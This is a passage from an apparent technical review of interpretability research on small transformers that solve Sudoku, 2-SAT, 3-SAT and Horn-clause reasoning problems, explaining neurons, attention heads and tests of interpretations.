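The model has nearly always computed the digit for a naked single before its last MLP. Kniazev and Fijalkow applied the logit lens just before that MLP to about 1.07 million naked singles from 487,725 board states. The correct digit ranked first among the nine placements for its cell in 98.77% of cases.

But a ranking within a cell doesn't show whether the cell is ready to fill. In the simplified sum, 9 gets +3 whether it is the only candidate or tied with 8, which would also get +3 if the row had no 8 yet. So the model needs something else to signal that only one candidate remains.

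Kniazev and Fijalkow found this signal in the last MLP. For each cell and neuron, they calculated the neuron's average activation when the cell had one candidate, and subtracted its highest average for any other number of candidates. Most differences were close to zero. A cutoff of 3.0 selected 91 of the layer's 3,456 neurons, each for one cell. Of the 81 cells, 71 have one such neuron and 10 have two.

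Such a neuron raises all nine placements for its cell by nearly the same amount and leaves other cells almost unchanged. It may seem odd that it doesn't favour the right digit, but it doesn't have to. If z₉ and z₈ are the logits of two digits in the cell and b is the boost, the ratio of their probabilities is

exp(z₉ + b) / exp(z₈ + b) = exp(z₉ − z₈)

The boost cancels out. It doesn't cancel in a comparison with another cell, where only one of the two logits has changed. Suppose `R3C5=9` has a logit of 5, `R3C5=8` has 1, and `R7C2=4`, in a cell that still has two candidates, has 6. If these were the only three options, their probabilities would be:

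| Placement | No boost | Boost of 3 | Boost of 11.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `R3C5=9` | 26.8% | 86.7% | 98.2% |
| `R3C5=8` | 0.5% | 1.6% | 1.8% |
| `R7C2=4` | 72.7% | 11.7% | 0.003% |

The boost makes the model fill row 3, column 5 instead of the wrong cell, and 9 remains about 55 times as likely as 8 there. The method relies entirely on the earlier ranking. In the 1.23% of naked singles where a wrong digit came first, an equal boost makes the model more likely to write that digit.

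Kniazev and Fijalkow tested the neurons on 1,000 boards with two naked singles. On each board, they fixed the neurons for the cell the model was about to fill to their average activation. The logit of the correct placement in that cell fell by 11.4 and its probability by 0.59, while the logit of the other naked single rose by 0.66. The other naked single is a strong control because general damage to the network would have affected both cells.

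### A boost of 3 and a drop of 11.4

The paper also reports that an active neuron adds 3.00 logits on average to each placement in its cell, which appears to conflict with the drop of 11.4. These neurons are in the last MLP, so no later layer could amplify their effect. Even in the cells with two neurons, their boosts would total only 6 logits.

The likely explanation is that the two numbers measure different things. Kniazev and Fijalkow calculated the 3.00 from the neurons' output weights, so it is apparently the effect per unit of activation. What a neuron actually adds would be its activation multiplied by that amount. Replacing the activation a with its average ā should then lower the logit by about

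3.00 × (a − ā)

A drop of 11.4 corresponds to a difference of 3.8 in activation. This is plausible because the selection required a difference of more than 3.0 between naked singles and other states. Some cells also lose two neurons, and the per-unit effect ranges from 0.87 to 4.48 across neurons.

The network also rescales the residual stream before it computes the logits. Removing a large vector from the stream changes that rescaling, which could explain part of the drop and perhaps the small rise in the other cell. One could check this directly by multiplying each neuron's activation by its output weights on the same 1,000 boards and comparing the result with the measured drop.

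### What the neurons need to detect

Kniazev and Fijalkow identified the neurons by when they activate and what they write. This doesn't explain how the neurons detect a naked single, which is harder than it looks because one neuron can't do it from the presence facts alone.

Suppose digits 3 to 8 are already ruled out in a cell and 9 is possible, so only 1 and 2 matter. The cell is a naked single if its row has a 1 and its column has a 2, or if its row has a 2 and its column has a 1. But 2 is still possible if the row and column both have a 1, and 1 is still possible if both have a 2. Together, the two naked singles contain the same four facts as the other two cases. If a weighted sum of these facts gives each case a score, the scores of the two naked singles therefore add up to the same total as the scores of the other two cases, so no threshold can have both naked singles above it and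 both of the other cases below it.

The network must therefore combine the facts non-linearly before the neuron applies its threshold. The MLPs in the middle layers could do this by computing separately whether each digit is still possible. A neuron in the last layer would then only need to detect that eight of the nine digits are ruled out. Nobody has traced this step, so the published circuit explains less about how the model recognises a naked single than about how it acts on one.

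### Ties and hidden singles

When a board has several naked singles, the model divides its probability among them. On the boards with two, the split was roughly even. Training rewards an even split because the solver that produced the traces wrote all the available naked singles, in random order, before trying any other rule. The model's output is the most probable token, so small differences in the logits determine which naked single it writes next. The source of those differences is unknown, but any of the naked singles is a correct move.

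The solver's priorities may also explain why naked singles get such a large boost. The solver used hidden singles only when no naked single was left, so naked singles have to outrank every hidden single. A model trained on a solver with different priorities might not need the same neurons.

The model must handle hidden singles differently, and Kniazev and Fijalkow don't identify a circuit for them. Suppose row 5 is missing a 4, and only the cell in column 9 can take it. That cell may also allow 7 and 8. In the simplified sum, 4, 7 and 8 would all get +3, and raising all nine digits equally would leave them tied. The model has to raise the 4 alone, because no other cell in the row can hold a 4. Heads that compare cells within a row could contribute, and so could neurons tied to a row and a digit rather than to a cell. Researchers could search for such neurons as they did for naked singles,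 by comparing activations when a digit has one possible place in a row and when it has several.

### Learning to guess

When no forced move is left, the model has to guess. Giannoulis and colleagues studied this guessing using the same architecture as Shah and colleagues. Their training traces contain a token marking the end of rule-based filling, a number for the current level of guessing, and then the guess. If the guess leads to a contradiction, the model writes a dead-end token and tries a different digit in the same cell. Trained on these traces, the model solved 98.9% of 100,000 random puzzles.

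Their loss function counts every valid next move as correct. If S is the set of valid moves and pᵢ the probability of move i, the loss is

L₂ = −Σ_{i∈S} log pᵢ

This rewards an even split among the valid moves. Kniazev and Fijalkow's random ordering has a similar effect with an ordinary loss, because any of the available forced moves could come next in the trace.

However, imitating a solver doesn't teach a model to guess well. In Kniazev and Fijalkow's traces, the solver picks a random cell from those with the fewest candidates and tries its digits in random order. Traces with failed guesses also train the model to write failed guesses, as Giannoulis and colleagues point out about their first method.

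The second method allows only one guess. If the simple rules can't finish the puzzle after that guess, the model starts again with no memory of the attempt. A guess that lets the rules finish the puzzle is called a backdoor. The model trains only on successful guesses, and samples from its probabilities when it has to guess. Nearly all random boards have a backdoor, so this method can solve 99.8% of them.

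If S is now the set of backdoors, the expected number of attempts is

L₁ = 1 / Σ_{i∈S} pᵢ

A model that puts a total probability of 0.4 on backdoors needs 2.5 attempts on average. Training on L₁ can give different results from training on L₂. Suppose a puzzle has two backdoors. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.01 give an expected 1.10 attempts, while 0.4 and 0.4 give 1.25. Yet L₂ is 4.71 in the first case and 1.83 in the second, so training on L₂ favours the slower policy. This is because L₂ penalises a low probability on either backdoor, even though one backdoor is enough to solve the puzzle.

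The model trained on L₁ needed a median of 1.5 guesses, compared with 2.2 for L₂. Giannoulis and colleagues calculated that an imaginary guesser that knows every correct digit but picks its cell at random would need a median of 2.3. The trained model did better without being given the solution, so it must have learned which cells are useful to guess in. Much also depended on finding the right cell in Shah and colleagues' experiments.

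These results come from the model's behaviour, and the paper doesn't examine which heads or neurons rank the guesses. Kniazev and Fijalkow's analysis doesn't cover guessing either. The architecture prevents the model from changing the vectors at the placements of a failed branch, so to undo a guess, later positions must either give those placements less attention or receive some signal that cancels their effect. Blocking attention to the failed branch at later positions would help distinguish between these two possibilities. If later positions already give those placements little attention, blocking it should change little.

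### Selecting a strategy through the order of layers

In the models so far, every strategy has to use the same eight layers in the same order. In *Library of Layers (LoL)*, Rahmani, McLeish and colleagues (2026) built a transformer that can vary the order. It has four fixed layers at the start and four at the end. Between them, a small network called a router picks 16 layers, one after another, from a shared library, and it can pick the same layer more than once. The router chooses separately for each block of tokens, using only information from earlier tokens.

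Rahmani and colleagues trained a model with 360 million parameters on Sudoku traces from five strategies. Three search for forced moves: one sweeps the grid for naked singles, one looks for hidden singles, and one goes through the boxes digit by digit. The fourth follows each placement to the cells it newly forces, and the fifth backtracks. Each prompt included a tag for the strategy, but only the router received it, so the rest of the network could learn which strategy to use only through the router's choices.

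The researchers then worked out a typical path for each strategy by taking the layer with the highest average router probability at each step. On new puzzles, they replaced the tag with neutral filler and forced the model along one of these paths. The model followed the corresponding strategy nearly 100% of the time. To count as correct, a trace had to contain only legal steps, follow the strategy's rules and format, and reach the solution.

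This is convincing evidence that the path controls the strategy in this model. However, the design partly guaranteed this result, because it left the strategy no other route into the rest of the network. The forced path also fixes how strongly each layer changes the residual stream, so the researchers controlled more than the order of layers.

The five Sudoku strategies also use different formats for their steps, so a path might mainly select a format rather than a strategy. Rahmani and colleagues tested this on 8×8 mazes, where all five search methods use the same format, a list of visited cells. Forcing a path still produced the intended method almost every time, even though breadth-first and depth-first search, for example, differ only in the order they visit cells. The study doesn't identify what individual layers compute, so it is unclear whether the Sudoku strategies share parts such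 as a detector for naked singles.

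## What algorithm does a transformer learn for 2-SAT?

The analyses of Sudoku solvers explain particular heads, neurons and directions but leave other parts of the networks unexplained. In *Mechanistically Interpreting a Transformer-based 2-SAT Solver*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024) tried to explain an entire network, from input to answer. They chose a two-layer transformer and a problem with only two possible answers.

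Every formula in their data has ten clauses over at most five variables. Each clause is four tokens (an opening bracket, two literals and a closing bracket), so the colon after which the model answers is always the 41st token. The researchers generated random formulas, labelled them with a conventional solver, kept a million satisfiable and a million unsatisfiable ones, and trained the model on 60% of these. The format allows at least 10¹⁹ different strings, so memorisation can't explain good results on new formulas. The network has one attention head in the first layer, four in the second, and 512 neurons in its MLP. After 1,000 passes through the training data, it classified 99.76% of the test formulas correctly.

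### Collecting the clauses

The first-layer head combines a clause's two literals at the second literal, the first token where a head can do this. There it attends mainly to that token and the one before it. At the colon, its attention is nearly uniform, with each of the 41 tokens getting between 2.1% and 2.9% regardless of the formula. Such even attention could carry information about which literals occur in the formula, but not about which of them share a clause.

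As in the maze model Stan, the attention scores split into terms for tokens and terms for positions. In the first several clauses, the position terms favour bracket positions, but the token terms push attention away from brackets, so attention goes to the clause's first literal. Palumbo and colleagues also used the weights to calculate the worst case over all possible formulas, and found that in every clause after the first, the second literal puts more than half of its attention on its own clause. In the first clause, the only other token available is the opening bracket, which contains no useful information.

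In the second layer, the heads at the colon attend mostly to the second literals, where the combined clauses are.

### Thirty-four neurons that can only vote for "satisfiable"

The model's output vectors for *s* (satisfiable) and *u* (unsatisfiable) are almost exact opposites, so one logit is always about minus the other. The model answers *s* when the logit for *s* is positive. This logit is approximately

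logit(s) = −r + Σ_i w_i a_i

where r is what the second layer's attention subtracts directly, a_i is the activation of neuron i in that layer's MLP, and w_i is the neuron's weight on the logit. Across the formulas Palumbo and colleagues analysed, r was always positive and less than 6, so the model answers *u* unless the neurons add enough to overcome it.

Only 35 of the 512 neurons have a weight that isn't practically zero, and one of those is too weak to matter. The other 34 all have positive weights above 2.9, so none of them can move the answer towards *u*. The model therefore has no detector for contradictions at this stage. It has to identify satisfiable formulas and classify the rest as unsatisfiable.

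To find out what the neurons respond to, the researchers took each of the 32 possible assignments to five variables and averaged each neuron's activation over all the formulas that the assignment satisfies. Neuron 10 averaged about 1.5 for TFFFF, which makes x0 true and the other four variables false, and much less for most other assignments. For every assignment, at least one neuron raised the logit for *s* by an average of 2.9 or more when the assignment satisfied the formula.

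This suggests that the model uses brute force. It tests the formula on every possible assignment and takes the logical OR of the results, answering *s* if any assignment works.

### Working through a truth table

A formula with three variables shows how the method works:

`( x0 x1 ) ( ¬x0 x2 ) ( ¬x1 ¬x2 ) ( x0 ¬x1 ) :`

An assignment violates a clause when it makes both of the clause's literals false. Each of these clauses therefore rules out two of the eight rows in the truth table:

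| x0 | x1 | x2 | Clauses violated |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | F | F | `( x0 x1 )` |
| F | F | T | `( x0 x1 )` |
| F | T | F | `( x0 ¬x1 )` |
| F | T | T | `( ¬x1 ¬x2 )` and `( x0 ¬x1 )` |
| T | F | F | `( ¬x0 x2 )` |
| T | F | T | none |
| T | T | F | `( ¬x0 x2 )` |
| T | T | T | `( ¬x1 ¬x2 )` |

Only TFT satisfies every clause. If each row had its own neuron to test it, only the TFT neuron would activate, and it would make the model answer *s*. Adding the clause `( ¬x0 x1 )` would rule out TFT too, so all eight neurons would stay at zero and the model would answer *u*.

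A neuron can test a whole formula in one step because attention adds up information from all the clauses. Palumbo and colleagues show that, if each clause has a fixed vector, a neuron's input before the ReLU is

z = b + Σ_h [Σ_C p_h(C) · n(C)] / [Σ_C d_h(C) · n(C)]

Here n(C) is the number of times clause C occurs in the formula, and d_h(C) measures how strongly head h attends to C. The number p_h(C) combines that strength with the clause's effect on the neuron, and b is a constant.

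Suppose a single head attends equally to all ten clauses. A clause that the neuron's assignment satisfies has no effect, a violated clause has an effect of −20, and b is 1. If v clauses are violated, then

z = 1 − 20 · v/10 = 1 − 2v

When there are no violations, z is 1 and the neuron activates. Any violation lowers z to −1 or less, so the ReLU outputs zero. This computation doesn't depend on the order of the clauses or use the result for any other assignment. Several heads can each apply a different test, so one neuron can also activate when either of two assignments satisfies the formula.

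This construction proves that the architecture can evaluate assignments in this way, but the trained weights may not follow it as neatly. The researchers used the trained neurons' activations to work out what each one does. They also found that each head in the second layer attends more to clauses with certain literals, but they advise against reading much into these patterns, because the heads and neurons make sense only in combination.

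### Why the model doesn't follow implications

A textbook algorithm for 2-SAT would avoid the truth table. A clause with literals a and b means that if a is false, b must be true, and if b is false, a must be true. Each clause therefore gives two implications:

¬a → b and ¬b → a

The algorithm draws all the implications as arrows between literals and looks for a variable x with a chain of arrows from x to ¬x and another from ¬x back to x. Such a variable can't be true or false, so the formula is unsatisfiable. If there is no such variable, the formula is satisfiable.

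In the four-clause example, ¬x0 → x1 → x0, so x0 can't be false. If x0 is true, x0 → x2 → ¬x1 gives the remaining values, and the result is TFT again. The fifth clause creates a chain in the other direction, x0 → x1 → ¬x2 → ¬x0, so x0 can't be true either and the formula is unsatisfiable.

With n variables, a truth table has 2ⁿ rows, while the implication graph has only 2n literals and two arrows per clause. Going from five variables to 20 increases the number of rows from 32 to 1,048,576, but the number of literals only from 10 to 40. At 20 variables, a hidden layer of 512 neurons would be too small to have one neuron per row.

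The truth table has an important advantage for a small transformer, though, because it can check all the rows at the same time. Following a chain of implications one at a time can take up to nine steps with ten literals. Even path merging, which can double the distance covered at each layer, would need about five layers. This network has only two, and it uses the first to collect the clauses. It is wide enough for the truth table, however, since 32 tests fit easily into 512 neurons.

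Enumeration may also be easier to learn piece by piece. A neuron that tests a single assignment improves the model's answers on the formulas that assignment satisfies, even if no other neuron works. The training set contains about 600,000 satisfiable formulas, so each of the 32 assignments satisfies at least 18,750 of them on average. A partly learned method for following implications might be less useful, since a chain with a missing step proves nothing. Palumbo and colleagues didn't train models on more variables, so their study doesn't show at what size the model would stop enumerating, or whether it would then learn the implication method or fail. A transformer can avoid enumeration in principle, at least if it writes out its steps. *Can Transformers Reason Logically?* (2024) constructs one for 3-SAT whose written steps match those of a solver that deduces and backtracks.

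### Four tests of an interpretation

Palumbo and colleagues wrote their interpretation as a short program with three stages. The first turns the tokens into a list of clauses. The second applies 34 true-or-false tests to the list, one for each important neuron. The third returns *s* if any test comes out true. They divided the network to match these stages, after the first layer, after the second layer's neurons, and at the output.

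Comparing the network with the program requires translating in both directions. At each point i, a function α_i converts the network's vectors into the program's symbols, and γ_i converts symbols back into vectors. For example, after the first layer, each possible clause has a typical vector. α₁ maps the vector at each clause's second literal to the clause with the most similar typical vector. γ₁ places each clause's typical vector at its second literal and average vectors everywhere else.

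Let t_i be stage i of the network and h_i stage i of the program. T_i(x) is the network's state after its first i stages on input x, and H_i(x) is the program's state at the same point. R_i stands for the rest of the network after stage i, and t(x) for its final answer. The researchers call their four requirements axioms, and each must hold with a probability of at least 1 − ε on randomly drawn inputs:

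- **Prefix equivalence:** α_i(T_i(x)) = H_i(x). After running from the start, the network and the program are in the same state.
- **Component equivalence:** α_i(T_i(x)) = h_i(α_{i−1}(T_{i−1}(x))). When the program's stage i starts from the network's own previous state, it reaches the same result as the network's stage i.
- **Prefix replaceability:** t(x) = R_i(γ_i(H_i(x))). The network still gives its usual answer when the program does all the work up to stage i.
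- **Component replaceability:** t(x) = R_i(γ_i(h_i(α_{i−1}(T_{i−1}(x))))). The network still gives its usual answer when the program replaces only stage i.

The prefix tests are needed as well as the component tests because errors can accumulate from stage to stage. Palumbo and colleagues point out that a well-known earlier analysis of a transformer trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of clocks, offered evidence like the two component tests but none like the prefix tests. In the 2025 version of their paper, they apply their axioms to an existing interpretability study as well as to 2-SAT.

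These are the 2024 version's error rates for the first two stages. The second stage has two sets of results because the researchers tried two interpretations of its neurons.

| Stage | States differ | Answer changes after replacement |
|---|---|---|
| List of clauses | 0.0000374 | 0.0418 |
| Neurons, as decision trees | 0.182 | 0.0128 |
| Neurons, as disjunctions | 0.309 | 0.0029 |

The prefix and component tests give the same results here. For the list of clauses, they are the same test. For the neurons, both tests start from the same clauses because the program's list always matched the network's. All the numbers are upper ends of 95% confidence intervals, and the first corresponds to no errors in about 80,000 formulas.

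That perfect match treats `( x0 x1 )` and `( x1 x0 )` as the same clause. When the order also has to match, the error rises to 0.849, which means α₁ gets all ten clauses right about 15% of the time. Randomly guessing the order within each clause would succeed only about 0.1% of the time, so the network retains some information about order even though it makes no logical difference.

Replacing the first layer with the program still changed 4.2% of the answers. The replacement removes any information the first layer gathered at the colon, as well as any influence of earlier clauses on a clause's vector, and some of this evidently affects the answer. So the clauses can be read perfectly from the first layer's output, but that output isn't quite equivalent to a list of clauses.

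### Two interpretations of the same neurons

The disjunctions are the simpler interpretation of the 34 neurons. For each neuron, Palumbo and colleagues listed every assignment for which its average activation was above 0.5. The program predicts that the neuron activates whenever any listed assignment satisfies the formula.

The decision trees can also require that certain assignments do not satisfy the formula. The researchers trained each tree to predict whether a neuron's activation exceeded 0.5, based on whether each of the 32 assignments satisfied the formula. They limited each tree to four leaves, since larger trees were not much better. For neuron 29, the disjunctive list contains only FTTFF, but the tree predicts activation if FTTFF satisfies the formula and neither FFFFT nor TTTTT does.

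The trees predict the neurons better than the disjunctions do, with an error of 0.182 against 0.309. This is a strict test, because a formula counts as an error if even one of the 34 values is wrong. However, half the formulas are unsatisfiable, and those are easy because both interpretations predict that every neuron is off, which is almost always true. Nearly all the errors must therefore come from satisfiable formulas, where the trees get at least one neuron wrong about 35% of the time and the disjunctions about 60% of the time.

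Yet the disjunctions reproduce the model's answers better, with an error of 0.0029 against 0.0128. This is because the disjunctions in the published lists together include all 32 assignments, so the program returns *s* exactly when some assignment satisfies the formula. That makes it a perfect 2-SAT solver, which can disagree with the network only when the network is wrong. The network was wrong on 0.24% of the original test formulas, so one would expect an error of at most 0.29% on a smaller test set.

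The trees miss some satisfiable formulas. None predicts activation for a formula that only TFTFF satisfies, or one that only TTTFT satisfies, so the program wrongly returns *u* in both cases. The added conditions cause other errors. The tree for neuron 36 requires TTFFF to satisfy the formula and FTFTF not to, while the tree for neuron 150 requires the reverse. If only these two assignments satisfy a formula, no tree predicts activation, and the program again returns *u*.

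The network itself mostly lacks these gaps. When the researchers took its real activations, counted every neuron above 0.5 as true and applied an OR, the result differed from the network's answer at most 0.43% of the time. The trees' error rate of 1.28% is about three times as high, so a large part of their error probably comes from mispredicting activations rather than from the OR.

The extra conditions in the trees may be a side effect of how neurons weight clauses, rather than separate tests that the network performs. A neuron's input is a weighted combination of all the clauses, and some clauses may raise it more than others. If FFFFT also satisfies a formula, the formula can't contain any clause that FFFFT violates. If those clauses are the ones that raise neuron 29 most, the neuron would respond more weakly to such formulas without checking FFFFT. The weaker response does little harm,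 because other neurons can respond to FFFFT.

This conflict also limits what agreement on the final answer can prove. Any correct 2-SAT algorithm, including one that follows implications, would score as well on that test as the disjunctions do. Evidence for enumeration has to come from inside the network, and the neuron results provide it, although they are imperfect. Small trees built from a few assignments predict all 34 neurons correctly for roughly two thirds of satisfiable formulas, and there is no obvious reason why a network that followed implications would have neurons tied to complete assignments. The claim that this layer evaluates assignments is therefore well supported, but the disjunctive lists poorly predict which neurons will activate on a given formula.

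Formulas with a single satisfying assignment would help distinguish the two interpretations. For a formula that only TFTFF satisfies, the disjunctions predict activation in neurons 10, 416 and 492, while the trees predict that all 34 neurons stay off. Measuring the activations on such formulas would show whether the disjunctions correctly predict any that the trees miss.

### Why the activations had to be amplified

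The low replacement errors depend on how Palumbo and colleagues translated between neuron activations and true-or-false values. They counted any activation above 0.5 as true, but set the neuron to 2 when translating a true value back. When they used 0.5 in both directions, replacement changed up to 24.9% of the answers for the trees and 13.5% for the disjunctions.

The weights explain the difference. A neuron with a weight of 2.9 and an activation of 0.5 adds 1.45 to the logit for *s*, often too little to overcome what attention subtracts. At an activation of 2, it adds 5.8, which is enough by itself when attention subtracts its average amount. Unsatisfiable formulas aren't affected because the program leaves all their neurons at zero, so nearly all the changed answers must be for satisfiable formulas, which make up half the data. Without amplification, the network therefore misclassifies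 about half of the satisfiable formulas with the trees and about a quarter with the disjunctions. The disjunctions probably do better because they mark more neurons as true for the same formula, so the small contributions add up.

Real neurons often fall short of 2 as well. Neuron 10 averages about 1.5 on the formulas that TFFFF satisfies. For every neuron and every assignment it usually responds to, Palumbo and colleagues found a formula that the assignment satisfies but that doesn't activate the neuron enough. The network can still answer correctly because several neurons often respond to the same formula. Two neurons at 1 contribute as much as one neuron at 2, which may be why so many assignments have more than one neuron responding to them.

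The output stage adds up evidence and compares the total with a threshold. An OR approximates this, because the program records which tests succeed but not how strongly, and the network's output depends on that strength. The error on real formulas is only 0.43%, partly because they rarely produce one neuron just above 0.5 with all the others at zero. When the researchers created such states artificially, the approximation failed.

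Amplification also makes the replacement test less informative at this stage. Because a single true value is enough to force the answer *s*, the rest of the network must act as an OR. The test then mainly checks whether the program's 34 values include at least one true value for every satisfiable formula and none for any unsatisfiable formula. This explains why the replacement errors at the neurons, 0.0128 and 0.0029, equal the errors in the program's final answers.

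### Other ways to test the same interpretation

Causal abstraction is a related method that matches the variables of a simpler causal model to parts of a network, then tests the match with interventions similar to activation patching. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* introduced the other main alternative, which Brinkmann and colleagues used on their tree-searching transformer.

Scrubbing replaces activations with those from other real inputs, so it would not require translating symbols into vectors or choosing an arbitrary activation of 2. For the 2-SAT model, a researcher could take two formulas for which the program predicts the same 34 true-or-false values and swap the activations of all 34 neurons between them. If the model's answers stayed the same, those values would be enough to determine the answer at normal activation strengths.

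But the disjunctions would probably pass this test even though they so often fail to match the neurons. Two formulas with the same disjunctive values are either both satisfiable or both unsatisfiable, so swapping their neuron activations would rarely change the answer. The equivalence axioms expose the mismatch because they compare the internal states directly. Using them takes much more work, because the researcher must supply a program for the whole computation. In their present form, the axioms therefore don't suit partial explanations, such as the circuit that Kniazev and Fijalkow found for naked singles, although Palumbo and colleagues expect that similar axioms could be written for circuits.

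## Do models trained on harder logic problems propagate constraints?

The 2-SAT transformer could test every assignment at once because its formulas had only five variables. A model for larger formulas has to rule out many assignments together. Conventional solvers do this with unit propagation, a form of constraint propagation in which the solver sets a clause's last literal to true when all the others are false.

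### Why 3-SAT also needs guessing

This formula has three literals per clause:

`( x0 x1 x2 ) ( x0 x1 ¬x2 ) ( x0 ¬x1 x3 ) ( ¬x1 x2 ¬x3 )`

No clause forces a value at the start, so a solver has to guess. If it sets x0 to false, each of the first three clauses still has two literals that could satisfy it, so no other value is forced. Suppose the solver then guesses that x1 is false. The first clause now requires x2 to be true and the second requires it to be false, so the guess fails. The solver backtracks and sets x1 to true. The third clause then forces x3 to be true, the fourth forces x2 to be true, and the resulting assignment satisfies the formula.

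Guesses are easier to check in 2-SAT than in 3-SAT. Making one literal of a two-literal clause false always forces the other to be true, so propagation continues until it either reaches a contradiction or satisfies every clause it has touched. If there is no contradiction, the solver can keep the guess permanently, because the remaining clauses contain none of the variables it has fixed. In 3-SAT, a guess can leave clauses with two undecided literals and fail much later, so a solver may have to try exponentially many combinations of guesses.

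### A transformer with weights set by hand

In *Can Transformers Reason Logically?*, Pan and colleagues design a transformer that carries out this procedure. For any limit on the number of variables and clauses, they give weights for a model with seven layers and five heads per layer that decides whether any 3-SAT formula within the limit is satisfiable. The model writes its guesses, deductions and backtracking as tokens. A higher limit needs different weights and wider vectors.

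With p variables there are 2p literals. The construction represents a clause C as a vector E(C) with a 1 for each literal in the clause and 0 elsewhere. A second vector N(A) has a 1 for each literal that the current assignment A hasn't made false. Their dot product counts the literals in the clause that are true or could still become true:

count(C, A) = E(C) · N(A)

These are the counts for the example formula:

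| Assignment so far | `( x0 x1 x2 )` | `( x0 x1 ¬x2 )` | `( x0 ¬x1 x3 )` | `( ¬x1 x2 ¬x3 )` | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x0 = F | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | guess |
| x0 = F, x1 = F | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | x2 and ¬x2 both forced |
| x0 = F, x1 = F, x2 = T | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | conflict |
| x0 = F, x1 = T | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | x3 forced |
| x0 = F, x1 = T, x3 = T | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | x2 forced |

A count of zero means a conflict, and a count of one means that the remaining literal must be true. That literal may already be true, as in the third clause of the last row, so the construction subtracts all variables that already have values before identifying new deductions.

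An attention head can find the lowest count in a single step if it scores each clause by −β times its count, where β is large. Suppose one of 88 clauses has a count of 1 and the others have a count of 2. With β = 5, the first clause gets about 63% of the attention, and with β = 10 it gets 99.6%. The head processes all the clauses in parallel, so the number of written steps doesn't depend on the number of clauses. But if β is fixed, the clause with the lowest count gets a smaller share of the attention in larger formulas, which makes the head less reliable. This is one reason the same weights can't work at every size.

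The model then chooses its next token using a prioritized list of rules. For instance, it declares the formula satisfiable if every clause contains a true literal, and backtracks if there is a conflict and a guess to withdraw. It finds the current assignment by adding up only the tokens after the latest backtrack marker, so the trace apparently has to repeat the surviving values after each backtrack. This leaves failed guesses out of the sum, whereas the Sudoku model trained on guessing traces must somehow cancel them.

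Pan and colleagues also wrote a tool that turns ordinary array code into transformer weights, and used it to build the model for up to 20 variables. The model was right on all 102,000 test formulas. For a formula with p variables, it could need to write as many as p · 2^(p+1) tokens, or about 42 million for 20 variables. On the test formulas, it never needed more than 8p · 2^(0.08p), or about 485 for 20 variables, because propagation made most guesses unnecessary.

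### What trained models learn from such traces

The construction proves that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. Pan and colleagues therefore trained ordinary transformers, the larger of which had 12 layers, on traces from a conventional solver. Each training set had 500,000 formulas, with either 6 to 10 or 11 to 15 variables.

Random formulas with many clauses per variable are usually unsatisfiable, so a model might do well on random formulas by exploiting statistics. The researchers therefore kept the ratio of clauses to variables close to the point where random formulas change from mostly satisfiable to mostly unsatisfiable. They also used three kinds of formula. "Marginal" formulas come in pairs that differ by one literal but have opposite answers, "random" ones are unpaired, and "skewed" ones favour some literals over others.

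On new formulas with the same numbers of variables, the models gave the right answer at least 99.1% of the time, even on a kind of formula they hadn't trained on. They followed the solver's rules at every token less often, in 86.06% to 99.40% of traces. The lowest share came from models trained on skewed formulas and tested on marginal ones with 11 to 15 variables. These models still got 99.81% of the answers right, so for nearly 14% of the formulas they reached the right answer with a trace that contained an invalid step. Accuracy on the answers therefore overstates how well the models learned the procedure.

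Accuracy fell drastically on formulas with more variables than in training. The researchers had shuffled the variable names so that every model saw all 20, so unfamiliar tokens can't explain the drop. They connect it to their theory, in which the size of the transformer depends on the number of variables. The theory explains why no fixed model could solve formulas of every size, but not why a model trained on 10 variables should fail on somewhat larger formulas. The hand-built model handles 20 variables with seven layers, so the trained 12-layer model probably has enough layers. It more likely learned a method tuned to the sizes it saw, perhaps with attention that spreads too thinly over longer lists of clauses.

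These results show what the trained models write but not how they compute it. To write a valid deduction, a model must identify a literal that the clauses force, but it could do this without the construction's counting heads. If a trained model does work like the construction, one of its heads should attend from the latest token to the clauses with the fewest literals left. Swapping that head's output between two formulas should change which literal the model writes next.

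### Propagation without guesses

Some logic problems require propagation but no guessing. *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (Vompa and Tammet, 2026) studies problems made of facts and rules, such as "if A and B, then C". This rule can be written as ( ¬A ¬B C ), which is a Horn clause. Once A and B are true, only C can satisfy the clause, so applying the rule is the same as unit propagation.

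The model has to decide whether a given statement, the query, follows from the facts and rules. Forward chaining solves this by applying every rule whose premises are known, adding the conclusions to the facts and repeating. If the facts are A and B and the rules are A ∧ B → C and C → D, the first round derives C and the second derives D. Vompa and Tammet trained their models on problems that need up to six rounds. A transformer that performs one round per layer would need six layers to answer the hardest of these without writing out any steps.

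Networks had trouble learning to answer directly without help. For example, the number of times the query appears in a random problem correlated at 0.43 with the right answer, so a model could do fairly well by counting. Vompa and Tammet reduced the correlation to 0.08 by adding nearly identical problems with opposite answers. They also trained each network to write out derivations as a second task, while preventing the direct answer from using the written steps. Without this second task, 16-layer and 32-layer networks were only 53.9% and 61.6% accurate on a test set with a different structure, where guessing would give about 50%.

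With both changes, direct answers on the same test set improved steadily as the researchers added layers:

| Layers | Direct, up to 6 rounds | Written steps, up to 6 rounds | Direct, 7–12 rounds | Written steps, 7–12 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 85.7% | 97.4% | 62.7% | 87.1% |
| 16 | 96.6% | 98.7% | 60.3% | 83.5% |
| 32 | 99.6% | 99.8% | 72.0% | 92.3% |
| 64 | 99.9% | 100.0% | 81.8% | 98.3% |
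| 128 | 100.0% | 99.9% | 93.2% | 98.3% |

These networks have no MLP blocks, so they compute only with attention and rescaling. Adding attention heads to an eight-layer network also helped, but direct answers were still worse than those reached through written steps.

### A probe for each intermediate statement

Vompa and Tammet then tested whether the networks derive intermediate statements before answering the query. In a forward-chaining network, the token for C in the example should come to indicate that C is provable, even though the query is only about D.

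Their probe uses the network's own output vectors for "provable" and "unprovable". These vectors belong to the last layer, and earlier layers may represent the same information in different directions. The researchers therefore looked for the orthogonal matrix R, a rotation or reflection, that best aligns the vectors at layer ℓ with those at the last layer:

minimise ‖H_ℓ R − H_last‖

Each row of H_ℓ and H_last is the hidden vector of one token. The probe applies R to a token's vector, rescales the result and compares how well it matches each of the two output vectors. This resembles the logit lens with a rotation added. Vompa and Tammet call the probe training-free because fitting R requires no provability labels. The lack of labels makes it hard for the probe to compute provability itself, as a trained probe might.

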